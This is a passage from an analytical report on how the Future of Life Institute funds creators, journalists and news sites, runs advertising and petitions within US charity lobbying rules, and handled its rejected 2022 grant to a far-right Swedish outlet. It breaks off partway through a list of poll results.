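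FLI bought entrants' labour and access to their audiences, rather than their agreement. A one-in-thirty chance of a prize is a weak reason to change one's mind about superintelligence, and most entrants probably found FLI's view at least plausible already. This is ordinary for a campaign, provided that viewers know about it. The published rules for 2024 and 2025 required entrants to tell FLI how they had used AI, but did not require winners to tell their viewers about the prize money.

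## Grants to news organisations and online creators

Media grants fund work that publishers, journalists and video makers will publish under their own names. FLI and the Lightcone Foundation, which holds much of what remains of Buterin's gift, have made such grants to YouTubers, a charity that pays for reporting on AI, and a news organisation that FLI's chair founded. In 2022 FLI nearly gave $100,000 to a foundation run by the editors of a far-right Swedish outlet.

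### Supporting a maker or buying a message

Audiences tend to trust people they already follow. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) points out that this trust lets podcast hosts charge higher rates for advertisements they read out themselves. A funder can pay such people to do independent work or to deliver the funder's message in a more trusted voice. Three features help to distinguish the two.

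| Feature | Support for a maker | Purchase of a message |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of topics | The maker proposes the subject and may reach any conclusion. | The funder sets the subject and the conclusion. |
| Approval of content | The funder sees the work when the public does. | The funder supplies the script or approves the result. |
| Duty to disclose | The maker must tell the audience who paid. | The maker may stay silent about the money. |

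How much control a funder has depends on whether it chooses the topics and approves the work, and the audience can take that control into account only if it is disclosed. An advertiser, for example, controls everything in an advertisement, but a clear label prevents the audience from being misled about that control.

A campaign unrelated to FLI used influencers to promote American AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, marketing agencies allegedly offered them thousands of dollars per video to share talking points about China. The influencers received suggested scripts and labelled some of their posts as adverts, but did not always make clear who was paying.

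### The Digital Media Accelerator

FLI launched its Digital Media Accelerator in 2025 to fund online creators who explain the risks of advanced AI. On the programme's web page, the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator*, it invites applications from people who already have a following and from people with a strong idea for reaching new audiences. It is "especially eager" to fund creators who will make AI safety a regular part of their output. It gives six examples of what it might pay for:

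- a series of YouTube explainers about AI safety
- a channel, such as a TikTok account, with daily AI news
- a newsletter that explains new AI safety research
- a short series on how advanced AI could affect jobs, from an account that normally covers something else, such as education
- more coverage of AI risk on an existing technology channel
- a podcast for general listeners on progress towards AGI

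FLI had funded 30 projects by April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper found that some videos backed by AI safety groups explain how researchers measure AI progress or show existing systems behaving unexpectedly, rather than discussing the most dire forecasts. Some of the creators post mostly about other subjects.

FLI does not list the recipients or the amounts on the programme's page. Petr Lebedev, who runs the YouTube channel SciencePetr almost alone, reports receiving "35k from FLI via the Digital Media Incubator", presumably meaning the accelerator. If he means US dollars and his grant is typical, the 30 projects cost about $1 million, but a single grant is weak evidence for the total. *What's going on in video in AI safety these days*, a list on the Effective Altruism Forum, names Siliconversations as another channel with FLI funding but doesn't give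 an amount or a programme.

Lebedev also received 120k from BlueDot for three videos promoting its courses. That is 40k per video, more than FLI's whole grant, which suggests that FLI was not paying advertising rates for his endorsement.

FLI's influence over topics has grown. The six example formats leave a creator a lot of room, and someone who reports AI news every day will sometimes report good news. Since September 2026, however, FLI has given priority to three subjects:

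- the AI industry's "race-to-replace" and how to move to a more "pro-human path"
- emerging risks, growing harms and worrying incidents involving advanced AI
- how people could lose control of advanced AI, and what would follow

The first of these subjects includes a conclusion. FLI uses "race-to-replace" to mean that companies are competing to build systems that replace people instead of helping them, so a creator who thinks the companies mostly want to sell useful tools could hardly make the video FLI describes. The other two subjects are also about dangers, but a careful creator could examine a reported incident and decide it was less alarming than it first looked.

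The published terms don't mention FLI reviewing or approving scripts or finished videos, though FLI signs a multi-page contract with its grantees that could include such a right. FLI may not need one, because a creator who hopes for another grant already has a reason to stay close to FLI's views. The preference for ongoing coverage makes a second application more likely.

FLI has a firmer rule on disclosure. Every creator it funds must disclose its support "in a manner appropriate for their platform", which is more than it asked of its contest winners. But creators can choose whether to do this in a spoken sentence at the start, which nearly every viewer hears, or in the description, which many never open.

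### Pindex and the AI Narrative Project

FLI funded educational videos long before it had an accelerator. By January 2023 it had paid for MinutePhysics videos on superintelligence and nuclear war and MinuteEarth videos on ozone destruction and nuclear winter. In the summer of 2024 it worked with Pindex, a YouTube channel run by John Leaver, on a video in which the actor Stephen Fry describes the risks of increasingly powerful AI. FLI wrote in its newsletter *New $4 million grants program!* that it had "helped to produce" the video, and called Pindex its partner.

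That makes the Pindex video more a co-production than a grant, so FLI probably had some say over its content before release. FLI did not say in the newsletter what it paid or which parts it worked on. It told its roughly 43,000 subscribers about its role, but most people who see a popular video do not subscribe to its producers' newsletters.

The AI Narrative Project raises a harder disclosure problem. FLI published the $250,000 grant in May 2026. Romain Vakilitabar leads the project, with PopShift, Metagov and RadicalXChange as collaborators. Its purpose is to "democratize AI discourse and engage storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media", according to FLI's *AI Narrative Project* (2026).

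"Democratize" suggests that more people should take part in the discussion, but the second half of the sentence specifies what the storytellers should cover. They could still disagree about how dangerous AI is or what to do about it. If the project leads a screenwriter to put a dangerous AI system into a drama, the audience may never learn that a campaigning group encouraged the idea. A television drama has no obvious place for the one-sentence sponsor mention that a YouTuber can make, particularly if the writer received only advice and no money.

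### Tarbell, its fellows and Transformer

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a nonprofit that pays for reporting on AI. It is best known for a fellowship that places early-career reporters in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, Time and The Verge for several months and pays their salaries. FLI's $150,000 grant was for a different programme, Tarbell Grants, which funds established journalists. FLI's *Tarbell* (2025) describes the subject of the funded reporting as "current & future harms from AI" and suggests topics including the inner workings of leading AI companies and their lobbying.

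FLI is a small donor to Tarbell. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, puts Tarbell's total funding at about $26 million. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave 89% of this. FLI gave about 0.6%, while Jaan Tallinn, who sits on FLI's board, gave $2.11 million, or 8%. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Tarbell had committed only about $400,000 in grants over the previous four years. FLI's gift was equal to more than a third of that amount.

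The connection became a public issue in late 2025, after a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. FLI was one of the groups in the story. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, and NBC then added a disclosure of FLI's funding of Tarbell. According to Tani, OpenAI was not frustrated with the reporting itself.

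Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that the centre "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". He described two firewalls, one between the donors and Tarbell's work and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms. People at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company also told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows. If this is accurate, FLI had no power to approve the NBC story. Its money also did not go to the programme that employed the reporter, although a grant for one programme can free up money for another. Still, readers had good reason to want to know about the link, because the story partly concerned FLI, and NBC told them only after a complaint.

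The education writer Stephen Downes objects that Tarbell exerts its influence before the firewall applies, when it selects the fellows. He is right that selection matters, because a funder who chooses reporters worried about AI doesn't need to tell them what to write. Tarbell says it judges applicants on journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment".

The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects, with only a handful of stories about positive uses of AI. But the review did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, who also write a lot about AI's harms. Several subjects on its list, such as the energy use of data centres and bigotry in AI models, do not particularly concern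 people who fear extinction from AI. Tani, who is more sceptical of the arrangement than Tarbell is, found that the fellows had produced newsworthy scoops, some of them positive about AI. He still thinks editors should hesitate before accepting reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view. Semafor, where he works, briefly had a Tarbell fellow and ended the agreement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

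Tarbell also publishes Transformer, a newsletter on AI for decision-makers. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* promises that funders do not choose or review stories and that the editors will disclose the relationship when they write about a funder. They did so in *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, a report on a public statement that FLI had organised. Just after the list of famous signatories, a sentence in brackets identifies FLI as the organiser and as "a donor to Transformer's publisher", so readers can discount the rest of the story accordingly.

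The disclosure mentions FLI's donation but not the outlook that Transformer and FLI share. Transformer's editors say openly that they cover AI on the assumption that transformative systems might arrive soon and might be dangerous to society. They would probably have found FLI's statement newsworthy without the donation, so the shared outlook may explain the coverage better than the money does.

In October 2026 Tarbell announced that it would give at least $10 million to newsrooms and media ventures by the end of 2027. The first grants were $250,000 for a team at NPR, the US public radio network, and $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video show made in partnership with NPR. FLI is not known to have contributed to this fund, but the fund's terms are a useful comparison. Tarbell sets priority areas, as FLI does. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) reproduces the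 list, which includes lobbying and incidents but also AI's "transformative potential", developments in China and the labour market. Newsrooms keep control of editorial decisions. Tarbell asks them to disclose its support, and it names its own donors above $10,000, so readers can trace the money past Tarbell to those donors.

### Improve the News and Verity

By far the largest media grants have gone to the Improve the News Foundation, which publishes the free news site Verity. Max Tegmark started it in 2020 as an MIT research project on using machine learning to classify news. The Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark* lists the foundation among the nonprofits he founded. The Improve the News Foundation's *Max Tegmark*, his profile on Verity, lists him as the current president of both organisations.

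| Funder | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | 2022 | $3.0 million |
| FLI | Published April 2024 | $3.25 million |
| Lightcone Foundation | Probably 2023 or 2024 | $4.158 million |
| Lightcone Foundation | Probably 2023 or 2024 | $3.845 million |

The years of the Lightcone grants are estimates because Kindora's dates are unreliable. The $3.25 million listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Improve the News Foundation* (2024) may include the $3.0 million from 2022, because FLI gives the date it published the grant, not the date it paid it. The total is therefore between $11.3 million and $14.3 million. Even the lower figure is about three times what FLI spent on its own media and marketing from 2021 to 2024, and 75 times its grant to Tarbell.

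Verity's software groups articles from many outlets about the same event. Editors then write a story page that separates the facts on which all the articles agree from the "narratives" on which they differ. Readers can choose their sources with two sliders. One runs from the political left to the political right, and the other from outlets that usually accept what governments and large companies claim to outlets that usually challenge it. The Improve the News Foundation bases the sliders on a machine-learning study of a million articles, which found these to be the two main kinds of bias.

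Verity's founders think people should hear even bad arguments, because nobody can be trusted to filter the truth for everyone else. They deny that the sliders will trap readers among views they already hold, and cite MIT research suggesting that easy access to a range of sources makes people less susceptible to false news. Verity fits the "pro-epistemics initiatives" in the roadmap that FLI showed Buterin, and is not a campaign about AI. It is probably closer to his wishes than much of FLI's later advocacy.

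Both of FLI's grants appear to give Verity wide freedom over topics. The 2024 grant is for general support and names no subject. Editorial approval is a separate question, because FLI and the recipient have the same president, Tegmark, who could influence Verity without a clause in a contract. This does not show that he interferes with its stories, and a format that sets out both sides makes a strong slant harder to hide. A better test would be to compare Verity's coverage of AI, including its stories about Tegmark and FLI, with that of outlets FLI doesn't fund.

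The foundation only partly discloses its ties to FLI. In its answers to common questions, it credits Tegmark with leading the original project and describes itself as "philanthropically funded", but that account of its history does not name FLI. Tegmark's profile shows that he runs both organisations but does not mention that FLI has given the foundation millions of dollars.

### The Nya Dagbladet case

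FLI's interest in media outside the mainstream led to its most embarrassing grant decision, which involved Nya Dagbladet, a small Swedish online newspaper founded in 2012. Expo, a Stockholm anti-racist organisation that investigates the far right, calls the paper pro-Nazi. In a January 2020 editorial, its editor-in-chief, Markus Andersson, cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. Before the 2022 election, another editor urged readers to vote for the Nordic Resistance Movement, a violent neo-Nazi group. The paper also promotes ethnopluralism, the doctrine that ethnic groups should live in separate territories.

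Andersson and his colleagues set up a foundation in 2022 with the stated purpose of promoting independent journalism, and it applied to FLI for $100,000.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2022 | The foundation holds its first meeting. Senior editors of Nya Dagbladet make up its board. |
| August 2022 | Tegmark signs a letter of intent. FLI will pay $100,000 once the foundation has registered. |
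| Early September 2022 | A county official doubts that the foundation's $9,500 is enough to run it. Andersson replies that an American foundation has approved $100,000. The county declines to count money not yet granted. |
| 20 October 2022 | The county registers the foundation, which now meets FLI's condition. |
| November 2022 | FLI tells the foundation that it will not make the grant, by FLI's account. |
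| 15 December 2022 | Expo questions Tegmark, who denies that FLI has approved any grant in Scandinavia. |
| Late December 2022 | FLI's lawyers tell Expo that FLI and its board had decided against payment before Expo's questions. |
| 13 January 2023 | Expo publishes its report. |
| 18 January 2023 | FLI publishes a full explanation. |

No money was paid, though any payment would in practice have come from Buterin's gift. VICE World News, which also obtained the letter, still described that gift as $25 million, the size of the grants programme FLI had announced in 2021.

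Expo found the letter in the county's public records. In his first reply, Tegmark asked where Expo had got "this incorrect information". He stopped answering after Expo showed him the letter with his signature. Three days later, Anthony Aguirre confirmed that FLI had not paid any money and did not plan to, and referred questions to Tegmark. FLI later attributed the silence to the death of Tegmark's mother on 15 December and the absence of other senior people.

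In his first public statement, on 14 January, Tegmark objected to Expo's headline and argued that the Swedish government evidently did not share its "pro-Nazi" description of Nya Dagbladet, since the outlet had received $30,000 in public funding in 2021. Two days later he added a passage calling neo-Nazi groups despicable and regretting that FLI had not understood the outlet sooner.

The fullest account is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023). FLI explains there that it wanted to reach readers across the political spectrum. It had classified Nya Dagbladet as "right-of-center with an establishment-critical slant", much the same distinction that Verity's second slider makes, and had noticed that it was one of few Swedish papers to oppose stationing nuclear weapons in Sweden. FLI also describes how it makes grants:

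1. It receives a proposal.
2. It evaluates and vets the proposal.
3. It decides that it intends to make a grant.
4. It tells the applicant.
5. It carries out further due diligence.
6. It sends a binding contract.
7. It pays.

The proposal passed the fourth step in August and failed the fifth in November, when FLI discovered that the paper endorsed ethnopluralism. On this account, FLI never formally offered a grant, and it disputed VICE's statement that it had revoked a "grant agreement". The legal distinction is fair, but Andersson treated the letter as an approved grant when dealing with the county, which is a natural way to read a signed letter that names a sum and a condition for payment.

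FLI's word is the main evidence that it withdrew in November. Its lawyers gave the same account in December, before Expo published, which makes it less likely that FLI invented the account afterwards. But FLI's statement does not reproduce the message it sent to the foundation, and Andersson refused to discuss the matter with Expo or VICE.

The failure of the first vetting is harder to explain. FLI argues that the newspaper downplays its extremism, and that people now make accusations of extremism so freely that FLI had learned to doubt them. Yet the Holocaust editorial had been public for more than two years, and Tegmark, who grew up in Sweden, could have read it. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy*, one commenter doubted that due diligence is normally meant to catch such problems. They expected it to cover formalities, such as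 whether a funder can legally pay someone, because repeatedly promising applicants specific sums and then withdrawing the offers would be disruptive.

Other commenters thought the forum owed FLI an apology for assuming bad intentions behind a careless mistake. Shakeel Hashim, who was then head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism and now edits Transformer, apologised for demanding an explanation within hours of Expo's report, but still found it worrying that the proposal had got so far.

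The only link Expo found between Tegmark and the paper was Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro. Shapiro had written for the paper for several years, and its website carried episodes of his podcast, on which Tegmark had been a guest. FLI denied nepotism, saying that the paper had never paid Shapiro, that the proposal asked for no money for him, and that his podcast carried no advertising from which he could profit. FLI also said that he was shocked by the revelations and planned no further association with the paper.

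This shows whether Shapiro would have gained financially, but not whether he introduced the paper to FLI or whether FLI trusted it more readily because he wrote for it. Shapiro declined to tell Expo whether he had been involved in contacts between FLI and the paper.

FLI responded by checking applicants earlier. Before a proposal can advance, it now asks about the organisation, its staff and its history, unless it already knows the organisation well or the organisation is obviously acceptable, as a major university would be. It also promised more internal review and, where appropriate, outside review. An earlier check would probably have stopped the letter of intent, since a search of the paper's own archive was enough to find the Holocaust editorial. FLI did not announce a rule that decision-makers must step aside when a relative has ties to the applicant.

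## Paid advertising, public statements and the limits of charity law

In February 2026 FLI began buying airtime on a large scale for a US advertising campaign called Protect What's Human. The campaign could cost up to $8 million, more than the $5.8 million FLI spent on all its media and outreach in 2025. US tax law lets a charity advertise freely about public issues and do a small amount of lobbying, but forbids it to support or oppose candidates. FLI's advertisements keep to public issues, which may be one reason they are so vague about what FLI wants.

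### Protect What's Human

The advertisements first ran on 9 February in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. In its launch announcement, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026), FLI promised an initial six- or seven-figure sum for each state and noted that several of them were considering new AI laws. All five states had a US Senate election in November 2026, and in four of them the sitting senator was not running.

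FLI made two 60-second films, "Hands" and "Wisdom", for television, streaming services and websites. They show farmers running their hands over wheat, carpenters cutting wood, children riding bikes and parents talking to their children. In one, the narrator says that "our hands built America" and that tools have never replaced the people who held them. In the other, according to Combs in *'Protect what's human'*, the narrator asks whether the next generation will have the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and whether they will be able to think for themselves. "Hands" ends with the text "Protect what's human, regulate AI."

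Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son took his own life after long conversations with a chatbot, has a prominent role in the campaign. She sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI and later settled out of court.

The narration leaves out FLI's main fear, that people could lose control of superintelligent AI. FLI's films are about work and relationships instead, which makes sense as marketing. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

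Anthony Aguirre, FLI's chief executive, was much more alarming than the advertisements, and more specific, when he spoke to Cardinal & Pine (2026), a North Carolina news site. He said the threat was "coming in like a freight train" and gave society "a year or two" to get a grip on it. He wants outside experts to test AI systems before companies release them, much as drug companies must test new medicines. The advertisements mention neither this proposal nor FLI's wish to prohibit superintelligence.

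FLI spent $1.2 million in North Carolina, which seems to be the only state with a published figure. If FLI kept its promise to spend at least $100,000 in each of the other four states, the first round cost at least $1.6 million. FLI announced a maximum of $8 million for the campaign, which some news reports treated as its actual cost. The actual total will probably not be known until mid-2027, since FLI's auditors finished the 2025 accounts in June 2026.

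Nearly all of FLI's money comes from the reserve that Buterin's gift created, though he publicly objected to this kind of campaigning a month after the launch. The opposing advocacy group Build American AI is tied to the pro-AI political fund Leading the Future. It had about $50 million in cash in late August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

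### One advertisement in five versions

Issue advertising is paid communication about a public question, without asking people to vote for or against a candidate. It can become lobbying when it tries to influence particular legislation, either through the public (grassroots lobbying) or through legislators, their staff or other officials who help to write laws (direct lobbying). Electioneering tries to influence who wins an election.

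The table uses the example of an advertisement about a bill, the AI Testing Act, and a senator running for re-election, all of them invented. The categories apply to charities that use the expenditure test, a set of spending limits explained below.

| Version | What the charity does | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It broadcasts: "AI should help people, not replace them. It needs rules." | Issue advertising |
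| 2 | It adds: "The AI Testing Act would make companies test AI before release. Congress should pass it." | Usually still issue advertising |
| 3 | It adds: "Call Senator Doe and ask her to vote yes." | Grassroots lobbying |
| 4 | It sends the text of version 2 to Senator Doe's office. | Direct lobbying |
| 5 | It broadcasts: "Senator Doe sides with the AI companies. Remember that on 3 November." | Electioneering |

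Version 2 names a bill and supports it but doesn't ask viewers to do anything, so it would not normally count as grassroots lobbying. Under the tax rules, grassroots lobbying normally has to refer to specific legislation, express a view on it and encourage people to act. Including a phone number or a petition addressed to legislators counts as encouragement. Naming Senator Doe as undecided also counts, even if the advertisement never asks anyone to call her.

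A stricter rule applies to paid advertising in the mass media. If version 2 ran within two weeks before a vote on a highly publicised bill, the tax authorities would presume that it was grassroots lobbying. For ballot measures, the voters are the lawmakers, so an advertisement that asks them to approve a measure is direct lobbying.

Another group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran a real campaign that resembles version 3. Its advertisements in Massachusetts told people to call their congresswoman, Lori Trahan, and oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to MacKenzie's announcement, *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*. Trahan had said publicly that she was working on a bill that would override many of those laws.

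The last step, from version 4 to version 5, has much more serious consequences because the ban on campaign activity is absolute (US Congress Joint Committee on Taxation, 2022). The boundary is also less clear, because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) considers all the circumstances, including whether an advertisement names a candidate, criticises the candidate's record and appears shortly before an election. An attack on Senator Doe's record in October could therefore count as electioneering even if it never mentioned voting.

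Judging by their published narration, "Hands" and "Wisdom" are closest to version 1. "Regulate AI" is a general demand that names no bill, and the films name no politician. FLI's launch announcement went further, criticising political funds for "electing Silicon Valley-anointed candidates" and promising to show how policymakers were at odds with their constituents. FLI could safely use opinion polls to show this, but an advertisement that made the same point about a named senator shortly before an election would be risky.

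### The expenditure test

By default, a charity may not make lobbying a "substantial part" of its activities. The tax code does not define "substantial", so the charity has to guess how much lobbying is allowed. It can instead file a one-page form to choose a clearer rule, the expenditure test in section 501(h). This test limits lobbying spending based on how much the charity spends on its charitable purposes, according to the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*.

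| Part of the charity's yearly spending | Share it may use for lobbying | Most this adds to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Next $15.5 million | 5% | $775,000 |
| Everything above $17 million | 0% | $0 |

The last column adds up to $1 million, the most that any charity can spend on lobbying in a year without paying a tax. Grassroots lobbying is limited to a quarter of a charity's overall limit (Political Law Briefing, 2026), so it can't exceed $250,000, even if the charity does no direct lobbying.

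FLI would have had the following limits if it used this test. The figures treat all of FLI's spending as charitable, which is roughly right because it spends almost nothing on fundraising.

| Year | FLI's spending | Limit for all lobbying | Limit for grassroots lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.47 million | $94,000 | $23,000 |
| 2023 | $16.3 million | $966,000 | $241,000 |
| 2024 | $17.4 million | $1 million | $250,000 |
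| 2025 | $46.2 million | $1 million | $250,000 |

Buterin's gift let FLI increase its budget about a hundredfold between 2020 and 2025, but its lobbying limit rose only about elevenfold. The share of its budget that FLI was allowed to spend on lobbying therefore fell from a fifth to about 2%.

The $1.2 million for North Carolina was nearly five times the yearly grassroots limit. If FLI had spent the full $8 million on advertisements that each named a bill and gave a phone number, it would have exceeded the overall limit by $7 million and the grassroots limit by $7.75 million. A charity pays a 25% tax on the larger excess (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), so FLI would have owed about $1.9 million.

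FLI could also have lost its tax exemption. The IRS can withdraw the exemption from a charity whose lobbying spending over a four-year period exceeds 150% of either limit. For FLI, the threshold for grassroots lobbying would be about $1.5 million over four years. It can run a campaign on the scale of Protect What's Human without risking its exemption only if most of the advertising isn't lobbying.

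### Which test FLI uses and what its sister organisation does

FLI can choose the expenditure test because it is not a private foundation, but it is unclear whether it has. Charities report their lobbying on Schedule C, an attachment to the Form 990. The IRS's draft *Schedule C (Form 990)* (2026) specifies that only charities that have chosen the test complete Part II-A. ProPublica's summaries of FLI's returns omit this schedule, and FLI's finances page does not mention the test.

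Either choice would be reasonable for FLI. The expenditure test gives it certainty and a generous definition of issue advertising. But the $1 million limit is low for an organisation of FLI's size, which is why many large charities keep the vaguer default rule. In 1955 a federal appeals court treated less than 5% of an organisation's time and effort as insubstantial. If the same share applied to money, which is uncertain, FLI could have spent $2.3 million on lobbying in 2025.

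FLI's known federal lobbying is well below either amount. It has hired the law firm Dentons, whose filings total about $450,000 through March 2026, according to Congress Wiki, a website that compiles lobbying disclosures. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists a former assistant to two senators among the lobbyists. The filings can't show whether FLI is within its tax limits, because they leave out grassroots and state lobbying and include some contacts with government agencies that the tax rules don't count.

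Unlike charities, nonprofits under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code may lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as that work is not their main activity, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). However, donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxes. Build American AI and Public First Action are both 501(c)(4) groups. Public First Action, which wants more regulation of AI, had raised more than $80 million by June 2026, including $20 million from the AI company Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

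The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has a sister organisation called Future of Life Action and Research, whose name suggests a similar purpose. There is little public evidence about it. FLI's 2025 accounts describe it as a nonprofit but do not state which section of the tax code it falls under. It owed FLI $2,883 for shared costs at the end of that year, so it was probably doing little then, though it may have had its own money and staff.

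Future of Life Action and Research does not appear to have paid for Protect What's Human, which FLI launched under its own name. If that organization is a 501(c)(4) group, it could run advertisements like version 3 without a spending limit. But if FLI gave it an unrestricted grant, the grant would count as FLI's own lobbying, up to the amount the group spends on lobbying. If the organization is another charity, it might not increase FLI's lobbying allowance, because charities under common control that use the expenditure test share a single limit.

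### The Campaign to Ban Deepfakes

FLI had combined public campaigning with legislation before. In 2024 it promoted the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes, which targeted realistic AI-made fakes of people's faces, voices or bodies. The Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2024* (2026) describes the aim as legal liability across the "supply chain", so that companies supplying the technology would share responsibility with the people who make the fakes. FLI's partners included the National Organization for Women, the youth group Encode and ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence.

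FLI credits its deepfake campaign with an "instrumental role" in supporting SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed, and in US Senate debates over whether federal law should override state AI laws. SB 1047 was mainly about catastrophic harm from the most powerful AI systems, so its connection to deepfakes was loose. FLI seems to have found allies through a harm that many people already recognised, then asked them to help with the danger it considers most serious. Protect What's Human takes a similar approach with jobs and children.

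The annual report gives no budget for the campaign and does not mention paid advertising. FLI spent about $1.9 million on all marketing and communications in 2024, so the campaign was almost certainly much smaller than the one planned for 2026.

### From the pause letter to the Pro-Human Declaration

FLI's advertising builds on a long series of open letters and declarations. These statements cost far less than airtime and let FLI present its position as widely shared.

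| Statement | Main request | Signatures listed by FLI |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Follow a set of principles for AI research and governance | 5,720 |
| Pause Giant AI Experiments, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 |
| Long-view leadership letter, February 2024 | Act on AI, climate change, pandemics and nuclear weapons | 2,672 |
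| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until two conditions are met | 134,015 |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Keep humans in charge of AI | Hidden |

The signature counts for the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) letters are approximate. *Protect what's human*, an FLI web page that asks readers to take action, lists more than 33,000 signatures for the pause letter in one place and 31,810 in another. FLI's annual report lists nearly 4,000 for the 2024 letter, which FLI wrote with The Elders, a group of former world leaders. People may have signed it through either organisation.

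The 2023 letter made headlines, but it asked AI companies to stop voluntarily, and none of the leading ones did.

FLI asked for more in 2025 in the Statement on Superintelligence, which it wrote and circulated. More than 1,000 people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had signed it by 22 October, when Nolan (2025) reported on it in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*. FLI's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is dated March 2026 on FLI's website, which can make the statement look newer than it is.

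The pause would have ended after a fixed period unless extended, while the prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". These conditions put the burden of proof on the companies, but the statement does not specify who would judge whether they had met it.

Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, argues that the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense and merely requires adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the first condition. The second goes further, because the public could reject superintelligence for reasons unrelated to safety, such as the loss of jobs, and the prohibition would then remain even if scientists had solved the control problem.

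*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) covers much more than superintelligence. Its five themes are human control, avoiding concentrated power, protecting the human experience, individual liberty, and accountability for AI companies. It lists more than 40 organisations as supporters, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Ben Cumming, FLI's communications director, said that no other issue had Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing".

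The breadth of the coalition makes it harder for politicians to dismiss AI regulation as a cause of the left or the right, but it also limits how much the members may agree on. Nearly everyone can support keeping humans in charge, but a teachers' union and a Christian group may want very different laws, and signing does not mean they agree with FLI about the risk of extinction.

Ekō, an international campaigning group that signed the declaration, runs a public petition for it. Ekō writes in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) that the declaration's organisers asked it to help create "the largest public campaign on AI in history". Another version of the petition, *Pro Human Declaration*, has a target of one million supporters. Ekō promises that the organisers will deliver the declaration to policymakers and company executives. The petition asks for laws but names no bill, so it too stops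 short of version 3.

The petition attributes the declaration to experts, artists, parents, workers and faith leaders. FLI's name appears only in a list of further reading, although FLI hosts the declaration on its website and counts it among its projects. A person could easily sign without noticing FLI's role. The text also attacks "billionaires like Elon Musk", whose pledge paid for FLI's first grant programme. FLI no longer accepts money from AI companies and names Musk's SpaceXAI on its finances page.

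A third version, Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans*, uses nearly the same slogan that FLI later gave to creators applying for its media grants. Someone could therefore come across the idea in an advertisement, a petition and a YouTube video without realising that all three were connected to FLI.

FLI followed the declaration with the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day meeting in Washington. It says more than 650 leaders and advocates attended.

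### The MisAnthropic statement

On 18 November 2026, ahead of Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public, a group of prominent people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

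The signatories disagree about much else. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists among them Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, and Beff Jezos (the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon), who is known for wanting faster AI development. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and fears that AI will cause human extinction, also signed.

FLI supported the statement, but there is no good evidence that FLI organised or paid for it. Max Tegmark signed as an MIT professor and as FLI's founder and chair. The same day, FLI published its own article, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). FLI may have known about the statement in advance, though it could also have written the article in a few hours. The Center for AI Safety, a separate nonprofit in San Francisco, says in *Anthropic is Not a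 Safe AI Company* (2026) that it joined the coalition as a signatory.

In September, FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, had already called for pressure on AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, according to the institute's *Artificial Intelligence*. The MisAnthropic statement avoids the legal limits on lobbying and electioneering because it attacks a company and mentions neither a bill nor a candidate.

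### What FLI's polls measure

FLI released a national US poll together with the Statement on Superintelligence. Its press release reported three results:

- 5% of adults supported the current situation of unregulated development.
- 73% wanted robust regulation of advanced AI.
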